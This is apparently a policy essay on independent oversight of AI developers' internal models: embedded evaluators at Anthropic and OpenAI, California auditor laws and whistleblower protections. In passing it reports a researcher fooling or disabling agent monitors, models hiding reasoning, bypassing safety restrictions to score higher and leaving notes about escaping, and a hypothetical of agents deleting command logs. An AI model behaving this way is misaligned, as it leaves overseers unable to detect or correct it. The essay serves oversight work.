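In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argued that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier. It called for embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work within a company and have the same access as its employees.

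In early 2026 a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for some weeks, testing the software that monitors the company's agents. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and fooled or disabled the monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard because the monitors can read a model's reasoning, and they would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had been reading the researcher's notes.

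In February and March, METR also examined the use of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Outsiders rarely get similar access to four developers at once. But the examination covered a single month, and the companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

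On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two firms already run a joint business group. Under Anthropic's own criteria, published in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough that Anthropic's fees may not make it dependent, but a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

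The METR arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October is much stronger. Six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

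Anthropic has given up the right to stop METR from publishing findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic may request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the kind of material removed and say whether it thought the removal was justified. In spring, Anthropic could still have vetoed METR's whole review.

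Not every evaluator gets these terms. UA.News describes three tiers, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

It is not yet clear how narrow the redactions will be in practice. When METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed-up was published three weeks after the announcement, most of the evidence METR found most informative was redacted. METR began that work in August, so the older terms may have applied. If the new terms applied, the categories of permitted redactions are wide enough to include what outsiders most need to see.

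### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November, the day California sued it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and to test the company's monitors.
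- Transluce, a research nonprofit, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire's role looks more like consulting than oversight. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

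Apollo's access is more limited than an employee's. It can examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and can speak only to staff whom OpenAI selects, though it may suggest names. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. OpenAI has promised not to withhold anything just because it is unfavourable.

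Apollo Research will publish two reports, but it can't include what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo is allowed to say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal. This right makes it harder for OpenAI to stay silent, because readers who see that the company declined to confirm, for example, three statements will know where to look, though Apollo might not be able to say what the statements were.

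In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but said the terms fell short of Altman's September promise. That criticism seems right, at least for Apollo. Apollo's work is still useful because it will look for attempts at subversion during internal use, where outsiders have had almost no evidence.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | What could still escape them |
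|---|---|---|---|
| Which internal systems exist? | METR can ask staff and look through internal tools | They see the models and training runs OpenAI agrees to include | At OpenAI, any model outside the agreed scope |
| What can they do? | METR can assess the models itself | Apollo can question unreleased models, including versions saved during training | Abilities a small team has no time to test |
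| How do staff use them? | Staff can talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Apollo studies internal use for signs of subversion | At OpenAI, most ordinary use |
| Does the company follow its safeguards? | METR can report on the company's practices | METR plans to test the monitors | At OpenAI, safeguards nobody has asked the assessors to examine |
| What has gone wrong? | METR can report on incidents | They see flagged behaviour and monitoring records within the scope | Incidents that neither the monitors nor the assessors notice |

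In each case the evaluators learn the answers first and check them, and the public learns them when they are published. Officials normally have to wait for publication too, unless they issue a subpoena.

### Can a guest be independent?

METR refuses payment, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still needs the companies to let it in. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them, according to the news site CalMatters.

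A company could apply this pressure without threatening anyone. Suppose METR writes a harsh report about Heron, and the developer lets the six-month arrangement lapse and gives the desks to somebody else. Other evaluators would understand why. They might then call a problem "significant" when they would otherwise have called it "critical", and readers couldn't tell that the wording had been softened.

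The record so far is better than this suggests. In May, METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and later that the company's models might already have crossed a warning threshold. Anthropic then gave METR more access. But Anthropic had just promised more scrutiny and had reason to want a critic with a good reputation. The harder test will come when a finding threatens a release or a large training run.

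An evaluator would be more secure in its position if the managers whose work it examines couldn't dismiss it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could help with this because it may request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the trust had not done so for the August 2026 report. The trust is part of Anthropic's governance, so a review it commissioned would still be less independent than one ordered by a state.

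In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects to Anthropic's comparison of its six evaluators with the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Bank examiners work in whole teams and follow procedures established over decades. Krell expects Anthropic's six to spend most of their time keeping up with the large volume of documents that employee-level access gives them. That is a fair argument for a bigger team, but even one evaluator who can ask staff in person why a monitor was switched off will learn things that a quarterly summary to Cal OES would leave out.

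### California's laws on auditors

In 2026 California passed two laws on outside auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations", which can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to Random Lengths News. In September Governor Newsom ordered agencies to speed up both.

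The two laws could make it harder for a company to hire a friendly auditor and call the result independent. But CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* reports that neither requires a company to use an auditor. A developer that wants no outsiders near Heron can ignore both. CalMatters describes Illinois's AI safety law, SB 315, as similar to SB 53, whose weakness is that nobody verifies what a company reports.

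California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits. He agreed at the time that safety protocols were necessary but feared that the bill would hold back innovation. After the summer's attacks, he asked for recommendations on several of the same ideas, due by 16 November 2026.

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, runs to 85 pages. Newsom's office announced it two days after the deadline in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Four outside experts advised on it: Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich, Jason Goldman and Gillian Hadfield. Several of its proposals bear directly on internal models:

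- The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment.
- The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise.
- Officials would consider assigning auditors to companies, so that companies no longer chose their own.
- Companies would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and more kinds of incident would count, including loss of control.
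- Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

Having the state assign auditors is the most direct way to address the pressure Saurous described. If officials chose Heron's auditor, the developer couldn't replace it after a bad report, and other auditors would have less reason to soften their own reports. Auditors might instead worry about pleasing the state, but the state doesn't sell the model, so it lacks the developer's commercial interest in a favorable report.

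Testing at every stage could matter even more, because it wouldn't depend on a release. But if lawmakers kept SB 53's definition of deployment, a company could argue that a finished model its staff used every day was past training and development but not yet deployed. A bill could avoid this by naming internal use.

The shorter deadline would have made little difference in July, since OpenAI told the public within a day of linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack. The wider definition of an incident would do much more, because it would cover similar attacks.

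If a company disclosed its computing power, officials could see when it was handing more of its research to agents, and an auditor could check the figure against the company's records. The auditor's work would be more useful to officials if they received the findings without the company's redactions. If they received only the public version, they might not know what the auditor had seen, even if they knew the auditor was honest.

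None of this is binding. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, when Newsom would have only weeks left in office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", a phrase that doesn't mention auditors. Anthropic's Tino Cuéllar said the company was encouraged that the report advanced the discussion of independent evaluation.

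### Cost, security and too few auditors

METR used about $400,000 worth of computing on a few days of agent activity. A year of continuous auditing would cost far more, though still little compared with training a frontier model. The larger burden may be the time the company's engineers spend finding and explaining records. The California report also suggests a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors, to fund public computing for researchers. This would make paid audits more expensive and raise nothing from audits by groups like METR that don't charge.

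Security is a stronger objection, because a foreign intelligence service could recruit or hack any outsider with a company laptop. Six more people add little risk at a company with thousands of employees, but a state system with many auditors and a government office that stores their unredacted findings would add more. The risk is manageable if auditors work on the company's premises, as OpenAI's assessors will, and officials read the most sensitive findings there too.

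The shortage of qualified auditors will be the hardest problem to solve. METR did the outside review of Anthropic's research risks, helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, joined both companies' embedded programmes and, according to Tom's Guide, is now investigating Anthropic's own incidents. If California required audits next year, it would probably have to send METR almost everywhere or license firms with less experience. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026), the California report is partly about making sure auditors assess risks accurately and don't just appear to.

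Large consulting firms could supply auditors fastest, but they are also the most likely to have other business with the developers. A strict independence rule would exclude many of them and leave too few auditors, at least at first, while a loose rule would let firms certify the safeguards of developers they do business with. California could ease the problem by starting with the most capable internal models of the few companies that SB 53 already treats as large frontier developers.

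## Employees as a source of information

Employees see how a developer uses its internal models as part of their jobs, while outside evaluators have access only for as long as the company allows it. An engineer who runs Heron's agents overnight, for example, sees what they do without needing a subpoena or a signed agreement. Employees could provide information about internal models months before a regulator thought to ask for it. But they depend on the company for their pay and shares, and each of them sees only part of the work.

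### What one employee can see

Before the company gave every employee an account, someone in sales might not have known that Heron existed. A company that worries about theft has good reason to divide its work into need-to-know groups, because a spy or a stolen password then exposes less. This also limits what any one employee could tell an official. A researcher may know that Heron writes most of her code but not that another group runs a copy without refusal training.

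| Question | Staff most likely to know | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Which internal systems exist? | Those who hand out accounts and computing power | Models that a separate group runs under a code name |
| What can they do? | The team that tests them | Abilities that users discover after the tests end |
| How do staff use them? | Users, for their own work; the monitoring team, more widely | Anything the monitoring doesn't cover |
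| Does the company follow its safeguards? | Staff who carry out the checks, or skip them | Exceptions that managers approved privately |
| What has gone wrong? | Monitoring and security staff | Failures that nobody noticed |

An official would need to hear from people in several groups to get the whole picture. Small groups also make it hard to report anonymously. If twelve people have seen a test result, a report that quotes it probably came from one of them. If the report also describes a meeting that four of them attended, the company can narrow its suspects to those four.

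### Who SB 53 protects

The whistleblower protections in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) cover employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", who are a small share of the staff at most companies. According to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), late amendments to the bill narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

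California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing covered employees for disclosing certain information, or using a policy or contract to stop them. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's rules on frameworks, summaries and incident reports. They can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. They can also use the state's existing whistleblower hotline.

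The new chapter does not protect reports to journalists or to Cal OES, the emergency office that receives the quarterly summaries. Under the chapter, an employee who knew that a summary was false would therefore have reason to go to the Attorney General instead. Other California law may protect an employee who reports a breach to Cal OES.

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it. Every month, the company must tell the employee who made the report how its investigation is going and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any whom a report accuses. Outsiders learn nothing directly from this process, since the company investigates itself. But directors who have received a written warning would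 find it hard to claim later that they didn't know about the problem.

Retaliation is difficult to prove, and SB 53 shifts much of the burden of proof to the company. If a company dismisses a safety researcher three weeks after she contacts the Attorney General, she has to show that her report was more likely than not one of the reasons. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway. While the case is pending, she can ask a judge for a temporary order against the company, and the judge must consider whether its conduct would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her legal fees.

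SB 53's fine of up to $1 million doesn't apply to retaliation, so an employee who is punished for raising concerns would normally have to sue. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a case from January 2026 in which OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53's burden of proof might have helped her, but it might not have applied, because harm to children from a product would probably not count as a catastrophic risk.

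### Three people who know about Heron

Suppose the company's published framework promises 24 hours of alignment tests before any model is used widely inside the company, but managers facing a deadline skip the tests for Heron. Weeks later, Heron's agents start deleting entries from the logs that record their commands. Three people know about both events: Priya, who tests models on the safety team; Tomas, an engineer who maintains the program that schedules experiments; and Lena, who works for a staffing agency that supplies people to read and label Heron's transcripts.

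Priya is a covered employee and can report both the skipped tests and the deleted logs. The skipped tests are easier to report because a company that breaks its own framework violates SB 53. To report the deleted logs, she needs reasonable cause to believe that they point to a danger large enough to count as catastrophic under the law. She could argue that agents able to hide their commands could also hide a large cyberattack, but a careful lawyer would still tell her to lead with the skipped tests. If the company had promised only to "review risks as appropriate", she would lose that stronger claim, so a vague framework weakens employees' protection as well as the Attorney General's case.

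Tomas probably isn't covered, although he could argue that looking after the logs is a way of managing risk. An older section of the Labor Code protects employees who report violations of the law, and SB 53 confirms that employees without its own protections can still use that section to report breaches of SB 53. Tomas can therefore report the skipped tests. He has no clear protection for reporting the deleted logs if deleting them was legal, and the company doesn't have to open its anonymous channel to him. He could tell Priya and let her report them, but SB 53 would not protect him for telling her.

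Lena may have read more of Heron's transcripts than either of them, but she has the least protection. Both laws refer to employees, and her employer is the agency. Unless a court treated the developer as her employer too, the developer could ask the agency to replace her. She could still report a critical safety incident through the public Cal OES portal, but officials don't have to read her report.

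In November 2026, the panel of experts advising Governor Newsom recommended extending the protections to contractors and former employees, CalMatters reported. The change would help Lena if her labelling work counted as managing risk. It wouldn't help Tomas, who is already an employee but whose job falls outside the definition. To cover him, lawmakers would have to protect anyone who learns of a danger through their work, whatever their job.

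### New York and Washington

Kwon and Casper found that New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions equivalent to SB 53's. But New York employees may not be worse off. Sayidali and colleagues point out that most state whistleblower laws protect only people who report violations of the law, and they name New York as the exception. Because of the state's general whistleblower law, Tomas might have more protection for reporting the deleted logs in a New York office than in a Californian one.

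No single federal law protects all whistleblowers. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only by government employees. Laws for private-sector workers mostly apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the July attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body. They conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected that person.

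The main proposal to change this is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced with colleagues from both parties on 15 May 2025. It would apply the "substantial and specific" standard to AI workers, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It would also protect people who report weaknesses that could let foreign powers or hackers steal AI technology. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, workers could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their supervisor, and those who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay.

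| Person | What California law lets them report safely now | What the federal bill would add |
|---|---|---|
| Priya, safety researcher | The skipped tests, and perhaps the deleted logs | Protection for reporting the logs without showing a catastrophic risk |
| Tomas, engineer outside the safety team | The skipped tests | Protection for reporting the logs |
| Lena, contractor | Probably neither | Protection for reporting the logs |

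The bill also has gaps. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to add temporary court orders against retaliation, which SB 53 already provides, and a ban on confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements that discourage reporting, modelled on a Securities and Exchange Commission rule. It also wants protection for people who go public when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

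Supporters of the bill have tried several routes through Congress without success. Twenty-two groups backed it in a letter to the chairman of the committee that holds it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Senate failed to open debate on the defence bill in July, by a vote of 50 to 46, and debate still hadn't begun in early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block.

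Legal 500 still described the bill as pending on 5 November, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so new committee chairs will decide what happens to any successor. The bill will probably be reintroduced because it has support in both parties, though that support hasn't yet got it a vote.

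### What staff told the public in 2026

Employees who speak publicly may describe an internal system or say how dangerous they think AI is. Both are useful, but investigators can check only the descriptions against company records.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) relays a Semafor report that his resignation was a large part of the motivation for an AI safety bill that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating. NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested, and giving up that money makes it easier to believe that he was sincere. It can't show that he was right, since no log or test result would settle how likely AI is to kill everyone.

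An open letter from staff, such as "Pacing the Frontier" (2026), can show that people who build these systems are willing to put their names to a position. To learn about a particular model, an official would probably have to interview the signatories.

Business Today's summary of the November 2026 Axios report on unreleased models includes several claims that someone with access could check. Some advanced models reportedly concealed their reasoning or gave misleading explanations of it, and some got better at bypassing safety restrictions to score higher in training. An evaluator who could read the models' unedited reasoning, as METR has done at four companies, could test both claims. The claim that researchers had found no reliable way to control the models during internal testing is harder to check, because it depends on how much failure makes a method unreliable.

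The rest was opinion, and the staff disagreed with each other. Some thought the companies could still fix the problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Some feared that executives would put commercial interests ahead of safety, which is a prediction about other people's motives.

Axios relied on more than two dozen people "familiar with internal discussions". They could include former employees and business partners, and readers can't tell how many of the sources had used the models themselves. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The report still revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for a recent model to strengthen security.

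Specific disclosures help officials know what to request. After Reuters described the notes that an internal OpenAI model had left about escaping, Alabama could ask for them in its subpoena. If the story had quoted only an anonymous employee's fear of AI escaping human control, the state's lawyers would have had much less to ask for.

### Shares and exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, left the company in 2024. Sayidali and colleagues write that he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares because he refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage OpenAI. The law offered him little protection, but the company backed down after the press reported on its exit terms.

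In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks were not yet illegal. California's SB 53 addresses part of this complaint by barring developers from enforcing contracts that stop covered employees from warning the Attorney General. A contract could still stop the same employees from telling a newspaper. It is also unclear whether the law protects people who have left, because its definition of a covered employee doesn't mention former employees. This matters for exit agreements, which most people sign in their last days at work or afterwards.

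Even a well-written law would leave employees with a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Suppose Priya earns $400,000 a year and has $2 million in shares that will vest over the next few years. The company dismisses her for making a report, and a court rules in her favour a year later. Double back pay under the federal bill would bring her $800,000, but unless she also got her shares back, she would be worse off than if she had said nothing. Any shares she still held would also lose value if her report hurt the company.

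### What happens to a report

Suppose Priya, an employee at an AI developer, tells the Attorney General that the company skipped tests. Regulators usually lack grounds for a subpoena, but her account could provide them. The state could then look for records of those tests, which should include dates and results. If another employee, Lena, anonymously told a reporter that "safety is a mess here", the state would have far less to look for.

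The public might hear nothing about covered employees' reports for a long time, because the reports, like the quarterly summaries, are exempt from California's public-records law. From 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly summary of the reports it has reviewed, with names removed. It must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, and because there are so few companies and their teams are so small, that could exclude most of the useful detail.

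Companies can fairly object that leaks make their staff less candid. An engineer who expects her messages to appear in the press may stop writing that a monitor is broken. Managers may respond to a leak by letting fewer people see incident reports, which leaves fewer people to spot mistakes. State investigators can do similar harm. Alabama asked OpenAI for the names of employees who had raised safety concerns. With those names the state would know whom to interview, but the request also made OpenAI compile a list of its own critics.

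Confidential reports to a regulator should do less harm than leaks, because the Attorney General has to weigh trade secrets and security before sharing the reports. A company can also reduce leaks by fixing what its staff complain about. The monthly updates in SB 53 may help, since an employee who can see that an investigation is making progress has less reason to call a reporter.

### Whether rare reports deter

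Few employees will ever report their employer, but defenders of whistleblower laws argue that a company behaves better if it knows that somebody might. Suppose a company skips tests, and each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If *n* people know, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.98^*n*.

| People who know | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
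| 5 | 10% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 40 | 55% |
| 400 | Over 99% |

The 2% figure is invented, and employees' decisions about speaking up aren't independent in practice. Colleagues share the same managers and fears, and each may assume that somebody else will speak up. But the table shows why a company can't easily keep a broken promise secret once a model is in wide use, even if nearly everyone stays silent. It also shows how much need-to-know groups reduce the risk of exposure, since a manager who skips a test that only five people know about is much less likely to be exposed than one who switches off a safeguard that 400 people use.

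The deterrent also depends on what the company has to lose. With 40 witnesses and the maximum fine for one violation, the expected penalty is about $550,000, which is very little for a company with revenue above $500 million. A lawsuit like California's against OpenAI, or a scandal during a sale of shares, would cost far more. The threat of a report is therefore probably better at deterring deliberate deception that would look terrible in public than at keeping a monitoring team from gradually falling behind.

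Kwon and Casper note that whistleblowers have to recognise a problem, understand its regulatory significance and accept the risk to their careers. OpenAI's staff may have had nothing to report in the week after the Hugging Face attack, because nobody there had yet linked it to the company's agents. But if an employee saw one of the earlier warning signs that California says OpenAI missed or ignored, and a manager dismissed it, that employee could have warned officials before the attack began.
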